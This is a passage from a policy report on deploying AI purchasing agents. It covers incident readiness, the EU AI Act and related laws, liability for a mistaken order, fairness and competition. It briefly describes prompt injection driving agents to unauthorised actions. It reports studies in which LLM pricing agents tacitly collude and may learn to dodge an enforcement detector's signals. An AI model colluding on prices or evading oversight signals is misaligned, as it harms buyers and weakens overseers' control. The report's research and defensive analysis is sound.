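The city can measure these times in a drill by revoking a test agent's credentials and recording when each partner starts refusing them. If each of 12 partners has a 95 percent chance of acting within an hour, all 12 would do so only about 54 percent of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). The Future Society (2026), reporting on a roundtable about serious AI incidents, found that response capacity often "exists on paper only" and that accountability is fragmented across the companies involved. A drill would expose the usual signs of these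 problems, such as an emergency contact who has left the company or a token that still works the next morning.

### When another organisation's agent does the harm

The city may also be the victim of an incident, for example if a supplier's faulty agent files 900 false invoices overnight. The city can block the sender and save its own logs, but it has to persuade the supplier to stop the agent and explain what happened.

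In a TechRadar opinion piece of 3 December, Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that NIST's guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The guidance in question appears to be NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say that deployers may use them too. (The document calls AI "super intelligence", the US government's current term.)

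It does provide for people outside the organisation. Under one practice, organisations create channels for reports and information from affected third parties. Another is titled "Coordinate with Affected Parties", and others cover notifying the government and sharing information publicly. But all of these depend on the organisation whose agent caused the harm. Because the practices are voluntary, the city cannot use them to make the supplier answer its call, so Parnes's objection has some force.

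The document's definition of a control incident is also hard to apply. It covers significant actions, such as unauthorised payments, that an agent takes without anyone's instruction and that break its operator's policies or controls. The agencies count an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so they don't treat prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. But the city would see the same 900 invoices whether they came from a fault or from an attacker's hidden text. A supplier's reporting channel should therefore accept both kinds of report and leave the classification until later.

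NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, which covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Its list of future work includes collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

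Until that work is finished, the city has to rely on the marketplace's terms for protection. They could require every seller to staff an emergency contact at all hours and to preserve its agent's records once someone complains. They could also let the operator suspend an agent after a credible complaint. A rival might file a false complaint during the busiest week of the year, so a suspension should lapse after a day unless the operator finds evidence to support it.

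## Meeting legal duties and assigning responsibility

The marketplace's terms bind only the organisations that accepted them, but some legal duties apply regardless of what anyone has signed. For example, if the buying agent sends an employee's medical letter to a supplier, data-protection law may require the city to report the breach within 72 hours. The city therefore has to know which laws apply to each part of its system before something goes wrong.

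### Mapping duties onto the system

The technology alone doesn't settle which laws apply. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, point out that an agent that screens CVs and one that summarises meeting notes may have the same architecture, yet the EU regulates the first far more strictly. They advise companies that build agents to start with an inventory of what the agent does, what data it touches, which systems it connects to and whose rights it affects. A deployer can do the same with four lists:

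| List | Entries for the buying agent | What the city needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | The city, the agent's vendor, the model company, the price-tool firm, the marketplace, suppliers, the payment provider | Who has which legal role, and who handles data on whose instructions |
| Data flows | Staff requests, quotes, invoices, logs | Which flows contain personal data, and which contract covers each |
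| Decisions | What to buy, from whom and at what price | Whether any decision affects a person's job, benefits or schooling |
| Places | The city, the country where the model runs, suppliers' countries | Which countries' laws apply, and whether data leaves the EU |

Most of the first list comes from the inventory of links. The list of decisions needs checking most often, because staff can change what an agent decides without buying or installing anything.

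### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act does not define "agent". According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model already cover agents, though the Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary".

Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. The buying agent's vendor is therefore a provider and the city is a deployer. The price-lookup firm supplies a component, but it is not a provider under the Act if its tool is an ordinary service.

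Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. These are AI systems used in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or for purposes listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, education and access to public benefits. Choosing office chairs is not on the list. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that most agents are AI systems but not necessarily high-risk ones.

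The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and general provisions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, and enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
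| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III purposes |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. Annex III systems would otherwise have had to comply from August 2026. The preamble to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

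So few of the Act's duties apply to the city's buying agent in December 2026. The city has to help its staff learn about AI, a duty that the Omnibus softened. The vendor has to design the agent so that people know they are dealing with AI. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from AAIF, the foundation that hosts MCP and A2A, notes that this isn't required when an agent talks only to another machine. Since the city can't always tell whether a person or a program is answering for a supplier, its agent should identify itself as AI every time.

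A high-risk system brings much more work. Its provider has to manage risks, write technical documentation, put the system through a conformity assessment (a check against the Act's requirements) and correct faults after sale. The deployer's duties, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, include:

- following the provider's instructions
- giving oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it
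- keeping the logs it controls for at least six months
- suspending the system if it may present a risk, and informing the provider and the authorities
- telling people when the system helps to make decisions about them

Public authorities also may not use a high-risk system that should be in the EU's database but isn't. A city that deletes its agents' logs after 90 days would have to change that policy before using a high-risk agent.

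### When a change makes the user a provider

Suppose the purchasing office also hires temporary staff through agencies. In 2028, it gives the buying agent access to the agencies' candidate lists and tells it to rank the CVs. Recruitment is an Annex III purpose, so the city has turned an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, even though nobody has changed the model or the code. The city therefore takes on the duties of a provider.

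The European Commission's *Article 25* contains this rule and two others. An organisation also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one. After any of these changes, the original vendor is no longer the provider, but it must still give the new provider documentation, known limitations and access for testing, unless it clearly stated that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. Many vendors will probably include such a statement because it is easy to add. The city should look for it before anyone connects the agent to a CV, because the city would then have to prepare a conformity assessment without the vendor's help.

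A substantial modification is a change that the original assessment didn't plan for and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a retailer whose system ranks outside applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the system for internal promotions and adds analysis of video recordings, it has probably made a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify, such as retraining the system on the latest year of applications, lowering the shortlist cut-off or accepting the vendor's newer model. A provider can cover many such changes by describing them in the original assessment, but this makes the assessment larger.

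The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes that the Act doesn't settle who must comply after someone fine-tunes a general-purpose model, and recommends addressing this in contracts. The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat the modifier as a new model provider if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. A city that only rewrites its agent's instructions does no training, so it falls below that threshold.

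CERRE finds it unclear whether an employer becomes a provider when its personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves. It warns that a low threshold for becoming a provider would catch many ordinary users. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, have an interest in a high threshold, but the concern is reasonable for small employers too.

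An agent may also start doing high-risk work on its own. If the buying agent is asked to find someone to cover the library on Saturday, it might open a folder of job applications and rank them. CERRE notes that the rule about changed purposes fits this case badly because nobody chose the new purpose. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The city can avoid the problem by denying the buying agent access to personnel files.

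### Other EU laws in December 2026

| Law | Does it apply in December 2026? | How it could affect the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Yes, since 2018 | Personal data in requests, prompts, memory and logs |
| NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity | Yes, through national laws | The city itself, if its country has included local authorities |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Partly. Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the main duties begin on 11 December 2027 | Makers of software that the city installs |
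| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Yes, since January 2025 | The city's bank and payment provider |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Only to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | People whom a defective product injures |

**Data protection.** Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. For a librarian's request, the city is the controller. The agent's vendor is normally its processor, and the model company is a further processor. Contracts must cover both relationships. If the model company also uses the request to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.

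Nannini and colleagues describe guidance from Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, on agents' memory. Deployers should keep memories from different users and tasks separate, limit how long they last and be able to erase a person's data on request. Under the AEPD's "rule of 2", an agent should have human oversight if it reads untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and also takes actions that affect people. A buying agent does all three if it reads suppliers' quotes and an employee's medical letter, then orders a chair for that employee. A clerk could fix this by replacing the letter with "needs lower-back support".

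**Cybersecurity.** The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must now send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. Nannini and colleagues note that the law may not cover an agent or tool that runs purely as a web service. This matters for the city because many MCP servers are remote web services. The general technical standards that manufacturers could use to show compliance are due on 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the main duties begin, and no product standard deals specifically with agents.

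NIS2 requires organisations in sectors such as energy and health to manage risks from their suppliers and to report significant incidents. DORA sets similar rules for financial firms, which must keep a register of their technology suppliers, secure rights to audit those suppliers and end their contracts, and remain responsible for work they outsource. The city isn't a financial firm, but its payment provider may pass some of these terms on to it.

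**Product liability.** The revised directive lets an injured person claim for a defective product, including software, without proving that anyone was careless. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a financial agent that recommends a sale based on old data and costs its client a lot of money. The client's claim would probably fail, because the directive compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial loss. The city couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of a bad purchase either, since only natural persons can claim. But if one of the chairs collapsed under a child, the child's family could claim against the chair's manufacturer.

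### Law and advice outside the EU

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, as is the 2026 guide to agents by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies in the other Five Eyes countries.

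Singapore's framework supports adopting agents with the right management, while the security agencies advise limiting them to low-risk tasks. Neither document creates a penalty. But a court deciding whether a company took reasonable care might ask why it ignored published advice, and a customer can make the advice binding by writing it into a contract.

| Place | Binding measures | Advice |
|---|---|---|
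| Singapore | General contract and data-protection law | The framework for agentic AI |
| United States | State laws on electronic contracts, and California's law on AI defences | NIST's work on agent identity and the federal practices for incident response |
| China | Rules for public generative AI services, labels on AI-generated content, the Cybersecurity Law | Voluntary technical standards |

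Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which predates language models and has been adopted by nearly every US state, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the deal. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that something else caused the loss.

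China regulates more of the technology directly. Its 2023 rules for generative AI cover services offered to the public, and since September 2025 companies have had to label AI-generated content. An agent that a company uses only internally falls outside the 2023 rules. The E-Commerce Law of 2019 is more relevant to purchases, because it binds a party to contracts made by the automated system it uses. Chinese and American rules on this point would usually lead to the same result for the city's chairs.

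### A wrong purchase in which every part met its specification

A librarian asks for 40 office chairs. The approved supplier Adler lists seating at 110 euros a unit, and a unit is a pack of four folding chairs. The pack size appears only on a web page linked from the offer, and the city's security rules forbid the agent from opening such links. The agent orders 40 units for 4,400 euros, and 160 folding chairs arrive.

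| Part | Its specification | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Write valid tool calls that follow the office's instructions | Requested 40 units of seating |
| Price tool | Report the average price per catalogue unit | Returned 105 euros |
| Agent | Choose the cheapest approved offer in the right category | Chose Adler's offer |
| Marketplace | Deliver offers and orders in the agreed format | Delivered both unchanged |
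| City | Check the supplier, the amount, the budget and recurring charges | Allowed the order |

**Who must report it?** The law probably doesn't require anyone to. The duty depends on what else happened:

| Event | Who reports by law | To whom, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong chairs arrive | Nobody | The city's contracts may still require notice |
| The agent sends the medical letter to Adler | The city | The data-protection authority, within 72 hours unless the employee is unlikely to suffer harm |
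| Attackers exploit a flaw in an installed price tool | The tool's maker | The national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours |
| A high-risk AI system causes a serious incident | The provider, whom the deployer must inform | The market surveillance authority, but only once the high-risk rules apply |

According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the last duty starts in December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, authorities will receive few reports about mistakes like Adler's, and even afterwards a harmless but expensive purchase won't count as a serious incident. If the marketplace wants to learn how often offers mislead agents, it has to require reports in its terms.

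Adler can undo the purchase by agreeing to take the chairs back. A two-hour cooling-off period would have ended long before delivery, and the EU's 14-day right to return online purchases protects consumers, not city governments. The city could ask a court to cancel the contract because of a mistake, but courts usually want evidence that the other side knew or should have known about the mistake.

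When programs trade with each other, it is hard to establish what each side knew. In *Quoine v B2C2*, decided in 2020, Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market rate. The platform had cancelled the trades, and the court ruled that it had no right to. The programs followed fixed rules, so the court looked at the programmers' state of mind to decide what each side knew. An agent chooses its own steps, so there may be no programmer whose knowledge a court could use to decide this.

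A model law that the UN's trade-law commission adopted in 2024 contains a different test. A company may not rely on an automated action if the company should have known that the other party didn't expect that action. The provision is optional, and a model law binds nobody until a legislature adopts it. The test might not help the city, since an order for 160 folding chairs looks normal to a furniture supplier.

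The city pays, at least at first. Suppose Adler charges 15 percent (660 euros) to take back the chairs, transport costs 240 euros, and the library spends 300 euros renting chairs for an event. The city loses 1,200 euros. To recover the money from a supplier of one of the parts, the city would normally have to show that the supplier broke a promise, but every supplier kept its promises.

### Why compliant parts do not make a compliant whole

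Each specification depends on assumptions about what the neighbouring parts will do. If part *i* promises Pᵢ, and the next part works properly only when Aᵢ₊₁ is true, then every connection has to satisfy:

Pᵢ ⇒ Aᵢ₊₁

The arrow means that the promise guarantees the assumption. Adler promised a price per catalogue unit, while the agent assumed a price per chair. The city could have tested each part separately many times without finding this mismatch. Even when every connection fits, the final result must also meet the librarian's needs, and none of the five specifications mentioned seating 40 people.

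In a more serious example from CERRE, a hospital uses four high-risk AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates the risk of an operation. System B uses this estimate when suggesting doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses the same estimate to set the alarm threshold for monitoring the patient afterwards. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds. Each system has passed its own conformity assessment.

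The vendor of System A then recalibrates it on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The change was in A's original plan, so it probably isn't a substantial modification. But a "high-risk" rating now describes a different group of patients from the one B and C were tested on. If a patient's rating drops from high to low risk, C loosens the alarm threshold and may warn the nurses too late, although nobody has changed C.

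The AI Act partly addresses this. A provider's monitoring after sale must include interactions with other AI systems where relevant, and the provider of a high-risk system needs a written agreement with its component suppliers. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that draft Commission guidelines also address systems where several components jointly influence a decision. But System A's vendor may not know that B and C exist. The hospital is the only party with a contract for all four systems, so it is best placed to require advance notice of updates and to test the systems together before each update goes live.

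The city has the same role in its smaller system. It should name one person to approve the whole process, from a librarian's request to a usable delivery, and repeat an end-to-end test whenever a part changes. For the chairs, the test could include an offer that sells them in packs of four. If the city has suppliers' certificates but no test of the connected system, this work probably isn't being done.

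### How far contracts, insurance and records close the gap

The city can ask the agent's vendor to promise a result instead of a process, for example that ordered goods will match the request in kind and number. This would move the 1,200-euro loss to the vendor. Suppose the city spends 480,000 euros a year through the agent, 1 percent of that spending goes to orders that fail, and each failure costs 27 percent of the order, as this one did. The expected loss is about 1,300 euros a year. If the vendor charges the city 6,000 euros a year, covering that loss would take more than a fifth of the fee. The vendor will probably raise the price, cap its liability or exclude mistakes that begin in someone else's catalogue.

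An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss. Many indemnities in technology contracts cover only claims by outsiders, such as a copyright owner, so they would not cover money the city itself wasted. An indemnity also helps only if the company that gave it can pay. A start-up that owes the same indemnity to 500 customers may be unable to pay if one faulty update harms them all.

The AI Act offers only limited help. The written agreement it requires with component suppliers applies to high-risk systems and mostly covers information and technical access, not who bears a loss. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, which a city could adapt even for an agent that isn't high-risk.

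Insurance suits losses that are rare, large and unrelated to one another. The loss on the chairs would fall below the excess on most policies, and a failure shared by hundreds of buyers may be too large to insure. Nannini and colleagues cite an analysis of insurance for advanced AI in which traditional insurers were adding broad AI exclusions while specialists covered only narrow risks. The city should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers an agent that makes an authorised purchase nobody wanted, because a policy that covers hacking or employee fraud may not cover this.

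The marketplace could instead run a fund to cover losses in which nobody broke a rule. A fee of 0.1 percent on 2 million euros of monthly trade would raise 2,000 euros a month, enough to cover one or two losses like the city's. If the average order is 2,000 euros, the marketplace handles 1,000 orders a month, and the fund would run out of money if more than about one order in 600 led to such a loss. Buyers should still bear part of each loss, or they would have less reason to check their orders.

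Delegation records can prove that the head of purchasing authorised the agent and that the agent stayed within its limits, which settles any claim that the order was unauthorised. Here, that helps Adler. The record would have helped the city more if the agent had sent its purpose with the order, such as "one chair each for 40 people". Adler's software could then have detected the mismatch, and the city could argue that Adler should have known about the mistake.

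For ordinary purchases, the cheapest protection is probably a contract term that makes sellers state how many items are in each unit and accept returns if they don't. That term would have put this loss on Adler, who could have prevented it by filling in one field. No contract can list every such misunderstanding, so the marketplace also needs a default rule for the rest. If every supplier's contract excludes the same loss, that is a warning sign.

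### Whether existing liability law is enough

Tang and Saadé argue that the law of agency, product liability and contract gives only partial guidance when an agent causes harm. They want legal doctrine to develop, and they want principals to be able to adjust or withdraw an agent's authorisation as its behaviour changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) finds that, by mid-2026, no major jurisdiction had passed a law directly on liability for agents' autonomous actions, and that existing law was being extended by analogy, with inconsistent results.

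The argument for relying on existing law is that courts can already hold a company responsible for what its software does. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. In February 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority similarly warned that deployers of agents remain fully accountable for data-protection risks.

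These examples show that a company can't easily blame its software. They are less useful for deciding how several companies should divide a loss, because Moffatt had only one company to pursue. But under existing law, the order for the folding chairs probably binds the city, and the city can recover only what its contracts allow. This result may seem unfair, but the parties can agree to a different one before they trade.

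People outside the contracts have no such opportunity. Suppose a supplier's agent sends false invoices to a small charity that has never joined the marketplace. The charity pays one of them, the supplier goes out of business, and the charity tries to recover the money from the agent's vendor. It would probably have to prove that the vendor was careless and that this caused the loss, using logs it has never seen. The new product-liability rules help claimants with evidence, but they don't cover the charity's financial loss. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped claimants obtain evidence and prove fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so the charity would have to rely on national law.

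## Protecting fairness, competition and other public values

The charity that paid a false invoice can point to its loss, but some of the people an agent market harms may never learn what happened. Suppose a local joiner makes good chairs for 105 euros and answers enquiries by email the next morning. The city's buying agent asks for quotes at 4 p.m., receives three from selling agents within a minute, and orders chairs at 110 euros by 4:02. The tokens are valid, the order is within its limits, and the law may not require the city to wait for a purchase this small. The joiner stops getting work from the city and may not know why.

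Security and compliance checks mostly compare one action with one rule. The joiner loses out through hundreds of permitted actions and isn't a party to any of them. An office that wants to be fair to people in the joiner's position therefore has to decide what else to measure.

### Turning values into measurements

| Value | What the city can measure | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fair treatment | Wrongful refusals in each group | One group's rate rises while the average improves |
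| Access without an agent | How often sellers who use email or phone receive requests and win orders | Staff tell such sellers to get an agent |
| Human appeal | Days until a person decides, and the share of refusals overturned | Nobody appeals, or the reviewer only runs the agent again |
| Freedom to change provider | Time and cost of a trial move to another agent | The trial keeps getting postponed |

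An average can hide unfair treatment. Suppose the city tests an agent that decides which suppliers join its approved list. It gives the agent 1,000 applications that clerks have already decided, and a careful review establishes which applicants really met the rules.

| | Suppliers with a digital catalogue | Suppliers without one | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Eligible applicants | 800 | 80 | 880 |
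| Eligible but refused by clerks | 80 (10%) | 8 (10%) | 88 (10%) |
| Eligible but refused by the agent | 24 (3%) | 24 (30%) | 48 (5.5%) |
| Ineligible but approved by clerks | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Ineligible but approved by the agent | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Clerks' accuracy | 87.8% | 90% | 88% |
| Agent's accuracy | 96.2% | 74% | 94% |

The agent halves errors and makes fewer wrongful refusals overall. But it wrongly refuses three times as many suppliers without a catalogue, perhaps because it misreads scanned forms. A manager who saw only the last column would miss this increase and approve the change.

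The city also has to decide which rate should be equal for both groups. In this example, 11 percent of applicants with a catalogue are ineligible, compared with 20 percent of those without. A perfect system would refuse the two groups at different rates, so equal refusal rates would require mistakes. Comparing wrongful refusals among eligible applicants avoids this problem, but someone has to re-check a sample of refusals to find the wrongful ones. Small samples can also mislead. If clerks wrongly refuse 10 percent of eligible suppliers, a random sample of ten eligible suppliers would include three or more wrongful refusals about 7 percent of the time.

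Appeals catch only some of the mistakes. If 3 of the 24 wrongly refused small suppliers appeal and all 3 win, 21 are still off the list. When an appeal succeeds, staff should therefore reopen similar refusals. Ghoroghi argues that parties whose commands a system can block are owed reasons, an appeal and a remedy, but leaves the recourse for a wrongful block as a research question. A useful reason from the city would be "no delivery terms found on page 2", because the supplier can check it. The person who hears the appeal needs the authority to overrule the agent and should read the original form, not the agent's summary.

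Suppliers also need to be able to change marketplaces. A supplier that leaves one after 500 good orders may have to start elsewhere with a newcomer's reputation score, which gives the marketplace power to raise its fees. The marketplace could give departing suppliers a signed history of their orders.

### How buying agents choose among sellers

The joiner's problem also appears in simulations. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built an artificial market where customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. The team, mostly from Microsoft, ran each experiment five times, with models that included GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

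The buying agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases. The paper reports a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering first, although the advantage was about 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (it accepted the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent). In such a market, a business gains more by replying faster than by improving its product.

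When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customer welfare fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. They measured welfare as the value of the needs met minus the prices paid.

A product's place in a list can also matter, but the evidence is less consistent. The most capable models in *Magentic Marketplace* chose each list position about equally often. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents picked the first of two products in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 percent when the products were otherwise similar. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that the favoured position differs widely between models, so no fixed order is fair under all of them.

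People have such biases too. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) measured an order effect of 4 percentage points in people, while agents' responses to order, ratings, price and nudges reached more than 90 points. One of the largest, Llama 4 Maverick's 93-point preference for the cheaper product, may be what a buyer wants, but a preference for whichever product comes first helps only that product's seller.

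A platform can profit from AI agents' bias toward top-placed products by selling the best position. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates platforms and sellers that exploit agents' biases without an agreement between them. The simulation adds up to 1.30 to the score of top-placed products, while differences in quality and price change a product's score by only about 0.15. Because the simulation assumes this strong bias, it can show the bias's effects but not how strong it is in a real shop.

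The city can remove most of this problem with ordinary code. The harness could collect quotes until noon the next day, discard those that don't meet the requirements, and rank the rest by total price. If the choice needs judgement, the harness could show the quotes to the model several times in random order and, if the model's answer changes, ask a person to decide. This delays orders by a day, so urgent ones would need an exception, and the city should count how often staff use that exception.

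### When selling agents keep prices high

Competition law generally forbids sellers from agreeing on prices. But sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if each learns that cutting its price makes the others cut theirs. Economists call this tacit collusion.

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes a simulated market in which two agents each set a price in every one of 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents couldn't exchange messages, and they were told to pursue long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate. Agents running GPT-4 soon charged more than the competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone.

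The wording of the instructions had a large effect. With one version, the two sellers together earned almost as much as a monopolist would. Another version included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales, and it led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. When the researchers rewound some runs and added a concern about price wars to an agent's notes, the agent charged more. In a 2026 revision of the paper, the results held with GPT-5.2.

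Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried three remedies. The collusion index compares the average price *p* with the competitive price and the monopoly price:

index = (p − p_competitive) / (p_monopoly − p_competitive)

An index of 0 means full competition, and 1 means that the sellers charge what a monopolist would. With a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925, the wording that led to high prices gave these results:

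| Remedy | Average price | Compared with competitive price | Index | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.730 | 17% above | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning in the instructions | 1.582 | 7% above | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Penalty that grows with overcharging | 1.508 | 2% above | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| Third seller with random prices | 1.325 | 4% below | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

(The last row uses a lower competitive price, about 1.38, because there are three sellers.)

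Adding a third seller had the largest effect, but an extra competitor lowers prices in most markets, with or without collusion. The penalty worked even though the agents didn't know the formula behind it. But it would be hard to copy in a real marketplace, because Garra calculated the competitive price from the simulation's demand formula, and no marketplace knows that formula for chairs. The sizes of these effects are also uncertain because each condition was run only seven times, with a single model.

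Collusion may be less stable when sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient sellers running DeepSeek-R1 priced 22 percent above the competitive level. The markup fell to 10 percent when one seller cared mostly about immediate profit, and to 7 percent when one had less access to its rival's past prices. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference (21 percent), because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

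More sellers helped only after a point. In the same study, prices were 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), however, simulated firms running GPT-4 kept average prices 12 to 32 percent above the competitive level, and tests with six firms supported the result. The city should still invite more suppliers, but it can't assume that five selling agents will compete.

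### A public governance graph for a simulated market

*Institutional AI* tested enforcement in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms could each make two products, and they could collude by taking one each. The researchers measured collusion partly by concentration, the sum of the squared market shares for a product. If the two firms sell equal amounts of a product, its concentration is 0.5. If one sells 80 units and the other 5, it is about 0.89 (0.94² + 0.06²).

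The governance graph is a published map of the statuses a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active, can move to warned, fined and suspended, and can move back through better conduct. One program checks public sales data for signs of market division, and another applies only the penalties that the map allows and logs each one. Fines were 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit.

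The design relies on a simple condition. If *p* is the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the cost of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, then collusion doesn't pay when:

p × S ≥ Δπ

If dividing the market earned a firm an extra 400 euros and the detector caught it half the time, the penalty would have to be at least 800 euros to offset the expected gain.

The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each paired with itself and with each of the other two. Each condition had 90 runs, which the researchers graded from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

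| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph lowered the average grade in all six pairings. The written prohibition had little effect, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with it than without it (3.60 against 2.93). Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, so buying from suppliers that use different companies' models may not protect the city from collusion.

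The main weakness is that the detector and the final grades both rely on concentration and specialisation, so the firms might have learned to avoid the signals that led to fines without competing much harder. Lower profits suggest some real change, but fines also reduce profits, and the main results don't include what buyers paid. There was at least one warning, fine or suspension in 81 of the 90 runs.

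In a real marketplace, the same detector could punish honest suppliers who are completely specialised, such as a joiner who makes only tables. The researchers allowed for normal specialisation by calculating what competing firms would produce, but a marketplace would need to know its suppliers' private costs to do that. Ghoroghi adds that such systems lack the proofs about incentives that older research on market rules developed over decades.

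### What these experiments leave out

The simulated sellers faced the same rival for hundreds of rounds or fewer, and a fixed formula set demand. Real suppliers face strikes, late deliveries and changing material costs, and their managers can override an agent. Buyers can also negotiate, postpone a purchase or repair their old chairs. These differences could make collusion harder, but suppliers who trade for years have longer to learn each other's habits than agents in a 50-round game.

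Keppo and colleagues note that field evidence on language-model pricing is scarce because companies have only recently begun to use it. Studies of other pricing software give some reason for concern. Keppo and colleagues cite one in which margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing, and Fish and colleagues cite another in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. Neither study shows that language-model agents are raising prices now.

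The marketplace could watch for prices that rise together without a rise in costs, and for suppliers that stop quoting on one another's products. Either pattern can have an innocent cause, such as a rise in steel prices, so it should trigger an investigation rather than an automatic fine.

### Whether a shop may shut out its customers' agents

Market rules can also determine which buyers' agents may enter. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon sued, and on 9 March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity's agents from protected areas of the store (Law360, *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com*, 2026).

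The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on 4 August for reasons explained in Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the user's machine. Its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and that the user is the one who accesses Amazon. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

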